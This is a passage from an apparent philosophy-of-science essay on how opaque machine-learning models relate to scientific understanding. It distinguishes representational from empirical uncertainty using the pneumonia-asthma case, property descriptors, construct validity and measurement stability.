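A saliency map describes the effect of changing a pixel, so it seems a little strict to call attribution maps associational. But the change is tiny and concerns only one input, so this makes little difference to what we can conclude.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. For example, a paper might report a successful probe and say that the model "encodes" the probed property. The figure is uncertain because language models coded the claims with limited human checking, and it falls to 47% if we treat some of the wording as convention. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking it to mean that the findings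 are unreliable.

Even a counterfactual claim about an internal feature can leave open whether the feature stands for a lesion or a tag if the researchers haven't seen the two vary separately. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ. A proof guarantees that it will recover the concepts that change if the differences are varied enough, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

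The hospital researcher could create such variation by editing scans to produce all four combinations of lesion and tag, and record the unit's activation for each. She could then take scans without a lesion, set the unit to its value for scans with one, and observe the output. If the unit's activation changes with the lesion regardless of the tag, and the output changes with the unit, she has good evidence that the unit carries information about the lesion, that the network uses the unit, and that the unit represents the lesion rather than the tag.

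If she only wanted to know whether the network's output depends on the tag, she could ignore the unit and test the network from outside, as Sullivan would prefer. Inspection is more useful when the question is about the unit itself, or when she does not yet know what to edit. An attribution map or autoencoder might then suggest a proxy she had not thought of, as the maps did for DeGrave and colleagues. But autoencoders tend to find common features, and probably simple ones, so they could easily miss a rare or complicated proxy.

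## Whether a correctly read feature shows what causes the outcome

Suppose the hospital researcher has edited her scans, intervened on the unit and shown that it stands for the lesion, not the tag. She knows what her network relies on but still doesn't know whether the lesion helps cause the disease. The pneumonia case Sullivan discusses, from a 1990s medical project, shows how much can still go wrong at this point. The feature that caused the trouble was a yes-or-no entry in a table, so nobody had to work out what a hidden unit stood for.

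### Pneumonia and asthma

The University of Pittsburgh project aimed to identify people with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home. These patients would usually be more comfortable there, and the savings could be large. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the average cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times that of care outside hospital.

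*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns rules. The study used the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Medical experts picked 46 variables that might help predict death, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each method predicted were most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

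*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. Under one example rule, a patient is at low risk if she is under 23 and her blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. The researchers could choose how heavily to penalise the program for giving a low-risk rating to a patient who then died, compared with the opposite mistake. With equal penalties, the program put 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 422 of them died. When the penalty for the first mistake was 30 times that for the second, the group shrank to 1,521 patients, of whom 15 died. This met the clinicians' request for a death rate of about 1%.

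In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to it with Lou and other colleagues. Their paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, reports that the rule learner had found in one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have taken away the treatment that made these patients low-risk.

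Sullivan attributes the low risk rating for asthma to the neural network. In Caruana and colleagues' account, the researchers saw the rule linking asthma to lower risk in the rule learner and felt certain that the network had learned it too. This was reasonable, since asthma was one of the network's inputs and the logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight. They could have checked by adding asthma to some patients' records and seeing whether the network's estimate of their risk fell.

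The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, although they knew several ways to deal with the asthma pattern, such as training the network without the asthma patients or removing the asthma variable. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could read its weights and correct them.

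The model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 is almost as easy to read. It adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from a few pairs of variables:

*risk score* = *baseline* + *f*₁(*age*) + *f*₂(*asthma*) + … + *g*(*age*, *cancer*) + …

*probability of death* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*risk score*))

A doctor can look at a graph of each contribution. On the 14,199 patients, the model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, an effect nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients without a blood urea nitrogen measurement had lower scores too, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

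Doctors can repair such a model by editing a graph. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.4 from the score, and a patient's other contributions and the baseline add up to −2.2. Her estimated risk is about 7% with asthma and 10% without it. Deleting the asthma term raises the 7% to 10%, and changing it to +0.4 raises it to 14%. But the doctors can't get the new number from the same data, because those data led to −0.4. Removing the asthma variable and retraining the model might not solve the problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated variable changes the remaining graphs, so the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease might then include part of asthma's negative contribution.

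### Does asthma lower the risk of dying?

Some invented numbers show how the pattern can arise. Suppose that doctors give intensive care to 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 10% of the others, and that within each group they choose at random:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 die (5%) | 25 of 100 die (25%) | 70 of 1,000 die (7%) |
| No asthma | 40 of 1,000 die (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 die (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 die (11.2%) |

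Patients with asthma do worse than the others under either kind of care, but better overall, because most of them get intensive care, which is more effective. If the hospital acted on the last column and moved the 900 asthma patients out of intensive care, we would expect about 225 of them to die instead of 45.

In this hospital, having asthma causes a patient's chance of dying to fall from 11.2% to 7%, because doctors respond to it. Even someone without asthma would benefit from having "asthma" written in her record by mistake. She would have a 90% chance of intensive care, and her risk of dying would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12%, or 4.8%. But it is false that asthma protects people when their treatment stays the same, and the hospital needs to consider this claim because it is planning to change the treatment.

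The abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* states this condition, saying that asthma patients have a lower risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively." In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, some of their advantage would come from what they did before they arrived at the hospital, and comparing patients who received the same hospital care would not remove that part.

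### Which kind of failure this is

Whether Sullivan is right to treat the case as a representational failure depends on what the user of the model concludes from it:

| The user's conclusion | Is it true? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| At these hospitals, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. | Yes | None |
| The output is this patient's risk of dying if we send her home. | No, it is her risk if she is treated as patients like her were. | Representational |
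| Given the same treatment, asthma makes people less likely to die of pneumonia. | No | Empirical |

Sullivan means the second conclusion, where the researchers want to know one risk but the output represents another. In the third, the user is wrong about a cause, even if she knows exactly what every input and output records.

The asthma entry is not itself a proxy for intensive care, because an asthma patient on an ordinary ward still has "yes" in that column and a patient without asthma in intensive care still has "no". The failure is therefore empirical if we ask about the feature and representational if we ask about the output. Both descriptions can be correct, as long as we specify the feature and the target.

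A user with a different purpose might make no mistake. An insurer, for example, wants to know how many of its customers will die under the treatment they normally get. Caruana (2022) says in his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is good for health insurance but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

The same records also have plainer representational problems. Cooper and colleagues explain in their 1997 comparison that the database does not distinguish a normal finding from a missing one, so "no asthma" includes patients whose asthma nobody wrote down. The findings on admission are also the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, so a doctor could be wrong to read the blood pressure entry as the pressure on arrival. When Caruana and colleagues examined the graph for heart rate, they found that 91%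 of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because someone had coded every rate between 40 and 120 as normal.

### From a fitted model to the population

The association between asthma and survival was at least real, and a scientist might want to use a network she can't read to establish similar associations. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König et al., 2022) proposes a way to do this without interpreting any of the network's units.

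Like Duede, they think a network as a whole can represent something even if its units and weights do not. In their view, the network represents how an outcome depends on the inputs.

What a network's output represents depends on how its builders penalise errors during training. Suppose ten patients have identical entries in every column, and one of them died, with death coded as 1 and survival as 0. The network has to give all ten the same output *c*, so its total squared error is (1 − *c*)² + 9*c*². This is smallest when *c* = 0.1, the share of these patients who died. For each combination of inputs, the best possible model gives the average outcome under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the probability of each class under cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers.

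The ideal model therefore describes a known property of the population, and a well-trained network approximates it. Freiesleben and colleagues use this in four steps:

1. The scientist states her question as a quantity that she could calculate if she knew the full distribution of the inputs and the outcome.
2. She finds a calculation that would get this quantity from the ideal model, perhaps with some further facts about how the inputs are distributed. They call such a calculation a property descriptor.
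3. She applies the calculation to her trained network and the data she has.
4. She estimates how far the result could be from the true quantity.

Their example uses data on students' grades in Portuguese and maths, both on a scale from 0 to 20, together with 30 other variables such as age and parents' education. The question is what maths grade to expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. A network that used all the variables had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 12.4 for a linear model with the same variables. But the network's output depends on 31 inputs, and the question mentions only one. So Freiesleben and colleagues average the outputs over the students who have a given Portuguese grade:

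*expected maths grade for Portuguese grade p* = average of *m*(*x*) over students whose Portuguese grade is *p*

Here *m*(*x*) is the output for a student with inputs *x*. The averages rose with the Portuguese grade from about 8 to 17 and were fairly flat outside that range, where there were few students.

Two errors can affect such a result. Model error arises because the trained network differs from the ideal one. Estimation error arises because the scientist averages over a limited number of students. To estimate both, Freiesleben and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, retrained the network and recalculated the averages. Most of the uncertainty came from model error, and it was much greater for very low and very high Portuguese grades. They note that the resulting intervals are valid only if the method is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out on average. The method can be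 biased because training optimizes overall prediction, which may not give the best estimate of one particular quantity.

They concede that a scientist could calculate these averages directly from the data, and that some evidence suggests other statistical methods do better for common questions. Their approach makes most sense when someone already has a good network or can't get the data it was trained on.

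### Two correlated inputs

A smaller example shows how the two errors behave when inputs are correlated. Suppose half of a large group of students study hard. Of these, 80% have good Portuguese, compared with 20% of the others. Let *S* be 1 for students who study hard and 0 for the rest, and let *P* be 1 for students with good Portuguese and 0 for the rest. The ideal model for the average maths grade is

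*m* = 8 + 5*S* + *P*

Of the students with good Portuguese, 80% study hard, so their average maths score is 8 + 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 13. Only 20% of the other students study hard, so their average is 8 + 5 × 0.2 = 9, which is 4 lower.

We might also ask how much better they are than students who study equally hard. That difference is only 1. A common method, the partial dependence plot, gives the same answer. It assumes that half of each group studies hard, as in the whole population, so the averages are 8 + 2.5 + 1 = 11.5 and 8 + 2.5 = 10.5.

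Both answers are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that two property descriptors for the same quantity must agree if there are enough data, so two that still disagree with enough data describe different quantities.

Now suppose that training produces a slightly different network:

*m̂* = 8 + 5.5*S* + 0.5*P*

It gives the same output as the ideal model for the 80% of students whose *S* and *P* are equal, and is wrong by half a grade for the rest. For the first question it gives 5.5 × 0.6 + 0.5, or 3.8, which is close to 4. For the second it gives 0.5, half the true value. Because hard study and good Portuguese usually go together, a network can give them the wrong weights and still predict well.

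Suppose a sample of 100 students with good Portuguese happens to include 75 who study hard instead of the expected 80. Even the ideal model then gives them an average of 8 + 5 × 0.75 + 1 = 12.75 instead of 13, and the difference is estimation error. A larger sample would usually bring the estimate closer to 13, but it would not correct the network's mistakes.

### What a causal claim needs

A school that is thinking of paying for Portuguese lessons wants to know something else, namely how much the lessons would improve its students' maths. Even the ideal model does not settle this, because the right answer depends on how the association came about:

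| What is going on | Effect of good Portuguese on maths |
|---|---|
| Hard study improves both subjects, and Portuguese also helps a little with maths. | 1 |
| Good Portuguese leads students to study harder, and it also helps a little with maths. | 4 |
| Hard study improves both subjects. Portuguese has no effect on maths, but help from parents, which nobody recorded, also improves both. | 0 |

All three could produce exactly the same grades and study habits. The school could retrain its network many times and get very narrow confidence intervals around 4 and 1 without finding out which of the three is true.

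Freiesleben and colleagues therefore say that property descriptors do not in general support causal conclusions, but they describe some conditions under which the descriptors can. One condition, the backdoor criterion, is met when the scientist can account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome by using other recorded variables, none of which is an effect of the feature. A partial dependence plot of the ideal model then gives the causal effect. The first row of the table meets this condition, and its answer of 1 is correct. In the second row, hard study is an effect of good Portuguese, so adjusting for it removes most of the effect we want to measure. In the third, parents' help is a common cause that nobody can adjust for.

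The conclusion is also safe if the inputs are causally independent of one another and each of them is a cause of the outcome, but *S* and *P* are clearly not independent. The scientist can also train the network partly on data from experiments, using methods that look for relationships that still hold after an intervention. In each case, she needs either experiments or strong assumptions that she cannot test with the data she has.

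### Sending asthma patients home

The numbers for asthma resemble the second row. Asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk of death, just as good Portuguese leads to hard study, which raises the maths grade. But the Pittsburgh researchers needed to know what would happen to patients with asthma if doctors treated them at home, not what effect asthma has.

Their database contained only patients admitted to hospital, so it could not show how those patients would have fared at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that any model learned from these data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. The 1% death rate in their low-risk group also came from hospitalized patients. The assumption seems to fail for patients with asthma, and no statistical adjustment could have revealed this from the inpatient data alone.

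They planned to test the assumption on a second group of patients. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues used records from that study, which followed 2,287 patients at five institutions for 30 days, including people treated at home. The researchers also predicted bad outcomes other than death. These included admission to intensive care, but only for serious problems such as respiratory failure or shock, so a patient sent there as a precaution would presumably not count.

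Data like these are a great improvement, but doctors had still decided who went home. If they sent home only asthma patients with very mild pneumonia, those patients would do well, and a model might again make asthma look safe. The researchers could compare patients who were equally ill, using the 158 clinical variables available before the decision. This works only if the variables include whatever the doctors noticed that influenced their decisions. For example, a doctor may have kept a patient in hospital because the patient looked frightened and exhausted, but not recorded that.

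A randomised trial would avoid this difficulty, and in 1997 Cooper and colleagues said trials would be the best way to validate predictions that patients could safely stay at home. But a trial in asthma patients would mean withholding intensive treatment from people doctors believe are in danger, and Caruana says collecting the correct data would be unethical. Doctors have to rely on what they already know about asthma and pneumonia, which is also what made them suspicious of the rule.

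### Features inside a network

In the pneumonia and school examples, each input already had a name, unlike the zoologist's pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to images, audio and video, where the inputs lack such names. To use it, a scientist needs a translation between the concepts in her question and the low-level inputs, and they call finding such translations one of the most pressing problems in the field.

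Suppose a medical researcher finds that a pattern of activations in a network trained on blood tests follows the level of a certain protein. She can then measure the protein in new patients, without the network, and see whether it predicts a disease. If it does, the association isn't an accident of her network or its training data. To find out whether the protein contributes to the disease, someone would have to change its level, for example with a drug, and compare the treated patients with an untreated group.

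As with the lesion that was only a scar, accurate predictions for new patients would not show whether the feature causes the outcome. If the Pittsburgh researchers had tested the asthma rule at ten more hospitals that also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, they would probably have confirmed it at all ten.

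## Whether the two uncertainties differ in kind, and when one can be left open

A critic could accept all of these examples and still say there is only one uncertainty. Whether a lesion helps cause a disease and whether a unit detects lesions are both factual questions, and researchers answer both by gathering evidence. On this view, Tamir and Shech have merely named two parts of link uncertainty, and someone else could name more.

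The two questions can call for different evidence. A trial of lesion removal can show, without involving the network, that lesions cause the disease, and edited scans can show what a unit responds to even if no one knows the cause of the disease. Psychologists have long argued about a similar pair of questions, and their debate suggests that the evidence can be separated this way in some cases but not in others.

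### Tests of things nobody can see

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how psychologists can show that a test measures an attribute when they have no fully adequate measure of it to compare the test with. They called this the problem of construct validity. A construct is an attribute that psychologists assume people have.

Suppose students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating. But if she says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague may suggest that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. To check, she could threaten students with the loss of money instead, or ask their friends how tense they are. Cronbach and Meehl say that if the scores turned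 out to be unrelated to social class, career aims and values, it would be fairly safe to reject the ambition explanation.

This supports the critic more than we might expect. The psychologist's prediction that high scorers will sweat depends on both a theory of anxiety and an interpretation of the test, so its success supports both. Cronbach and Meehl deny that researchers first prove the theory and then validate the test, or the reverse.

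However, they also describe evidence mainly about the test. They recommend watching people take it, which is rather like inspecting a network. If people who do badly on a mathematics test keep misreading the questions, the test partly measures reading, whatever the right theory of mathematical ability is. They report that a psychologist named Lucas used this method to show that a navy aptitude test involved two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

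The zoologist is in a better position than the psychologist because she can measure muzzles with a ruler. She can then compare her measurements with the unit's activations without a theory of why wolves have the muzzles they have. So for features like muzzles and lesions, there is separate evidence for the two links. A researcher who thought that a unit stood for anxiety would find the two links much harder to separate.

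The two claims are also about different things, the disease and the network. Retraining the network will not change whether lesions helped cause the disease, but it may change what a unit responds to, so researchers have to ask the representational question again for each new network. The two mistakes also need different repairs. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a psychologist who blames the test may build and validate a new one, whereas one who blames the theory has to revise it and collect new data.

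Whether the two uncertainties differ in kind seems partly a question about words. Tamir and Shech need only that either claim can be false while the other is true, so certainty about one cannot make up for doubt about the other.

### Existence and causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity more simply, saying that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They say that the validity theory of their day focused on meaning and correlation instead of reference and causality. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, quotes their view that all measurement procedures assume an attribute that plays "a causal role in determining what values the measurements will take."

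These two conditions seem to match Tamir and Shech's two links only in part. The causal condition resembles the representational link, because if the zoologist's unit stands for muzzle shape, differences in muzzle shape should produce differences in the unit's activation.

But existence is a much weaker condition than the empirical link. In the dispute over dating photographs, people doubted that foetal exposure to androgens affects sexual orientation, but nobody doubted that androgens exist or that foetuses are exposed to different amounts of them. Similarly, a thermometer can be a valid measure of a patient's temperature even if temperature has no effect on her disease. Borsboom and colleagues' definition concerns only measurement, so it includes no claim that a feature affects some further outcome.

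The causal condition also differs from the representational link. Suppose lesions help cause the disease, and doctors send most patients who have its symptoms to the scanner that prints tags. The lesions then indirectly cause the tags, so if we read the definition literally, a unit that detects tags is a valid measure of lesions. If the lesion is only a scar, that causal chain is missing and the same unit is not a valid measure. What the unit measures would then depend on what causes the disease, which seems wrong, though a defender of the definition could presumably require a more direct causal route.

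### Which link broke?

Even if the two uncertainties are distinct, a failed experiment may not show which of them was justified. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. A physicist needs several assumptions to derive a prediction, and when the prediction fails, she knows only that at least one of them is false. Cronbach and Meehl likewise say that when a prediction about a psychological test fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong." The test may not measure the attribute, the theory may be false, or the experiment may have been badly designed.

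Suppose the hospital researcher believes that lesions help cause the disease and that a certain unit detects lesions. She goes to the second hospital, where tags are unrelated to illness, and follows a large group of healthy people. She predicts that those whose scans activate the unit will fall ill more often than the others. If they do not, the lesion may be only a scar, or the unit may detect the tag.

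How much she should lower her confidence in each belief depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two beliefs are independent and that the prediction succeeds only if both are true. If she gave each a probability of 0.5, the failure lowers both to 0.33. If earlier trials had raised her probability that lesions cause the disease to 0.95, the failure lowers it only to 0.90, while her probability that the unit detects lesions falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. Cronbach and Meehl make this point without numbers. They say a theory may have enough support that we can reasonably treat an experiment as a test of the measure alone, or we may revise the theory instead if the measure is well enough supported.

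They think most cases in psychology fall somewhere in between, and that the connection between a measure and a theory can't be used until one of the two is better established. The hospital researcher can get firmer evidence about the lesions by asking a radiologist to mark them on the same scans. If people with marked lesions fall ill more often, the problem was probably with the unit. If they don't, her belief about the lesions is in doubt. She can also test the unit without knowing who fell ill, by comparing its activations with the radiologist's marks.

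An attribute like anxiety has no equivalent of the radiologist who can provide the marks. But psychologists can still investigate whether the test or the theory is at fault by using the same test for other predictions and trying other tests on the original prediction. If an anxiety test successfully predicts sweating, friends' ratings and performance after an electric shock, but fails to predict something else, the theory behind the failed prediction is the first thing to doubt. Cronbach and Meehl therefore value predictions that rely on largely independent parts of a theory more than repeated predictions of very similar behaviour.

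Psychologists can also use different measures for the same prediction. With networks, one way is to train several and compare them. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) proposes a requirement she calls measurement stability. Any two models that could legitimately have come from the same learning process should give roughly the same measurement for the same observation, though they may use different features to arrive at it.

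She uses records from chemical air-quality sensors to show how models can fail this requirement. She trained two linear models to infer the temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors, then tested them on later records. The models had similar errors and about equally accurate confidence estimates, and they lost accuracy at a similar rate when she added random noise to the inputs. Yet the difference between the temperatures they inferred depended systematically on the true temperature.

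A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose one thermometer exaggerates every departure from 20 degrees by a tenth and another understates it by a tenth:

| True temperature | First thermometer | Second thermometer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 31 | 29 | 2 |

The two thermometers' errors are the same size at every temperature, so they have the same average error. But someone who replaced one with the other during a heatwave would record a sudden change in temperature that had not happened.

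A disagreement like this cannot be due to a false theory about what temperature does, because neither reading depends on such a theory. Comparing models can therefore reveal a representational problem without raising the empirical question. Agreement does not rule out such a problem, since two networks that both rely on the scanner tag would agree. Žliobaitė's experiment does not show how often retrained networks disagree in practice, because she chose the sensors so that her models would rely on different clues. She says that a disagreement does not entitle us to declare one model valid and the other invalid. This is right if the models are all we have, but her data included the recorded temperature, so someone could have checked where each model went wrong.

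### Whether the distinction changes anything about opacity

Sullivan suspects that the distinction does not affect the overall relationship between opacity and understanding, partly because an opaque network can still represent its target adequately if representations need not resemble their targets. But the user also has to know what the network represents.

The distinction is useful here because opacity has no bearing on whether lesions cause disease, but it can prevent us from knowing whether a unit stands for a lesion. Testing the network on edited scans may settle that question even if no one understands how the weights produce the unit's activation. The obstacle is therefore ignorance of which features the network relies on, rather than opacity in general.

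Sullivan could accept most of this, since she says in the same reply that "feature importance becomes more salient" when we ask how to reduce link uncertainty. But if we use one term for both links, we may forget that we can have strong evidence from clinical trials and still not know what the network has learned. Her suspicion is most convincing when scientists use a network only to get ideas, because they can then test the ideas without it.

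### Hypotheses that someone else will test

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting them. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity causes trouble mainly in the context of justification. If researchers use a network to decide which idea to pursue, they can justify the idea later by other means.

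One of his examples is about mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. A knot's invariants are quantities that stay the same however we rearrange the loop without cutting it. Mathematicians suspected that geometric invariants were connected to algebraic ones, and they trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from a knot's geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

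The mathematicians then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs stood out, and from these they constructed a new quantity, the natural slope. They conjectured a relationship between the slope and the signature, found knots that violated it, and revised it into a theorem:

|2 × *signature* − *slope*| ≤ *c* × *volume* / (*injectivity radius*)³

Here *c* is a fixed constant, and the volume and injectivity radius are two further geometric invariants. The theorem's proof does not refer to the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the network had relied on an error in the data.

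In Duede's other example, researchers trained a network to predict which parts of the Earth's surface would have aftershocks. The network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory scored 0.583 on the measure that Zech and colleagues used for chest X-rays, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then looked for physical quantities whose pattern over the surface resembled the network's predictions. They found that three measures of stress, none of which was an input or an output of the network, accounted for nearly all the variation in these predictions. Duede says it doesn't matter whether the network represents any of these quantities internally, because only the new theory needs justification.

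This is right as long as researchers go on to test the theory against actual aftershocks. Until they do, they know only that a quantity matching the network's predictions is a good guide to the network. Other researchers later reported that a much simpler model predicted the aftershocks about as well. That result reduces the credit deep learning deserves, but it doesn't show that the three stress measures are irrelevant to aftershocks.

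In both examples, researchers could name the quantities in their hypothesis without interpreting any hidden unit. The geometric invariants were inputs, and the stress measures came from existing physics. The zoologist has only pixels, so she may have to guess what a unit stands for before she has a hypothesis to test. A wrong guess can waste her time, but it won't mislead her in the end if the test is independent of the network.

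That condition is easy to violate. Suppose the hospital researcher mistakes the tag unit for a lesion detector and hypothesizes that lesions accompany the disease. To test this, she collects 1,000 new scans from the first hospital and, to save time, uses the unit to find those with lesions. About 90% of the scans it picks out will be from diseased patients. But she would have got the same result even if lesions had nothing to do with the disease, because she has only shown that tags accompany it. If a radiologist marked the lesions instead, her misreading of the unit would not affect the test.

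Cronbach and Meehl gave similar advice in 1955. Until psychologists have evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to, they should treat it at best as a source of suggestions about people, which they have to confirm in other ways.

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also emphasise using interpretability methods for exploration. *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published article, says researchers can use them to find starting points for future investigations. This fits Duede's account well. But Zednik and Boelsen also want to use the methods to better understand what a model is a model of, which is a representational question. A wrong answer is a mistake about the network, and later testing a hypothesis about the world would not necessarily correct it.

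### When the model is the instrument

Sometimes scientists treat a network's output as the result, so no one will test it separately. Duede's example is networks that predict how proteins fold. In such cases, he says, good performance on a test set usually falls short of the justification a scientific discipline requires.

Measurement is another such use. *Are the AI models used in science really models?* uses cases from economics to argue that deep networks are measuring instruments and should not be called models. Boge, in *Models*, denies that models are measuring instruments and says we should see them as cognitive instruments. For representational uncertainty, the label matters less than how a scientist uses the output.

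Suppose the zoologist wants to know whether wolves' muzzles have become shorter over the past century, and uses a network to measure them in photographs. The true average has stayed at 10 centimetres, but the network adds 1 centimetre whenever there is snow in the background. If 80% of the early photographs have snow and only 30% of the recent ones do, the average reading will fall from 10.8 centimetres to 10.3. She will report that muzzles have shrunk by half a centimetre, when only the share of photographs with snow has changed.

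Her mistake is about what the readings stand for, and she has to settle that question. She can leave open what causes long muzzles and what effects they have, just as a doctor can take a temperature without knowing what the fever will do. She also doesn't need to interpret every hidden unit, as long as she can show that the final reading changes with the muzzle and not with the snow.

With muzzles, she can check the readings against a ruler. Checking is harder when people have no direct access to the quantity. To know whether a procedure measures a quantity, we seem to need another way of measuring it, and we would then have to establish the accuracy of that method too. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. Jensen and Stoll (2026) bring the term to machine learning in *Coordinating Machine Learning Models for Measurement*.

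Cronbach and Meehl describe how people dealt with the problem for temperature. They began with objects that felt hot or cold, and found that a column of mercury usually expanded when an object felt hotter. The column was more consistent than touch. Different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. By the time physicists explained the expansion by the motion of particles, people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first used to check it.

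People might come to trust a network in a similar way, even if its training data was labelled by unreliable judges. But the evidence for the mercury thermometer accumulated over many instruments that worked on the same principle. If a laboratory retrains its network, the new version may rely on different features, and Žliobaitė's comparison shows why similar accuracy is not enough for the old evidence to apply to it. The laboratory would at least have to check that the two versions agree on the same photographs, including unusual ones.

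The same network can be harmless as a source of ideas but misleading as evidence. Wang and Kosinski cited their classifier's success as support for the theory that prenatal hormones affect sexual orientation, so it mattered whether the classifier had responded to eyeshadow. If they had used the classifier only to suggest the theory, other researchers could have tested it by measuring hormones, and the classifier's response to eyeshadow would not have mattered.
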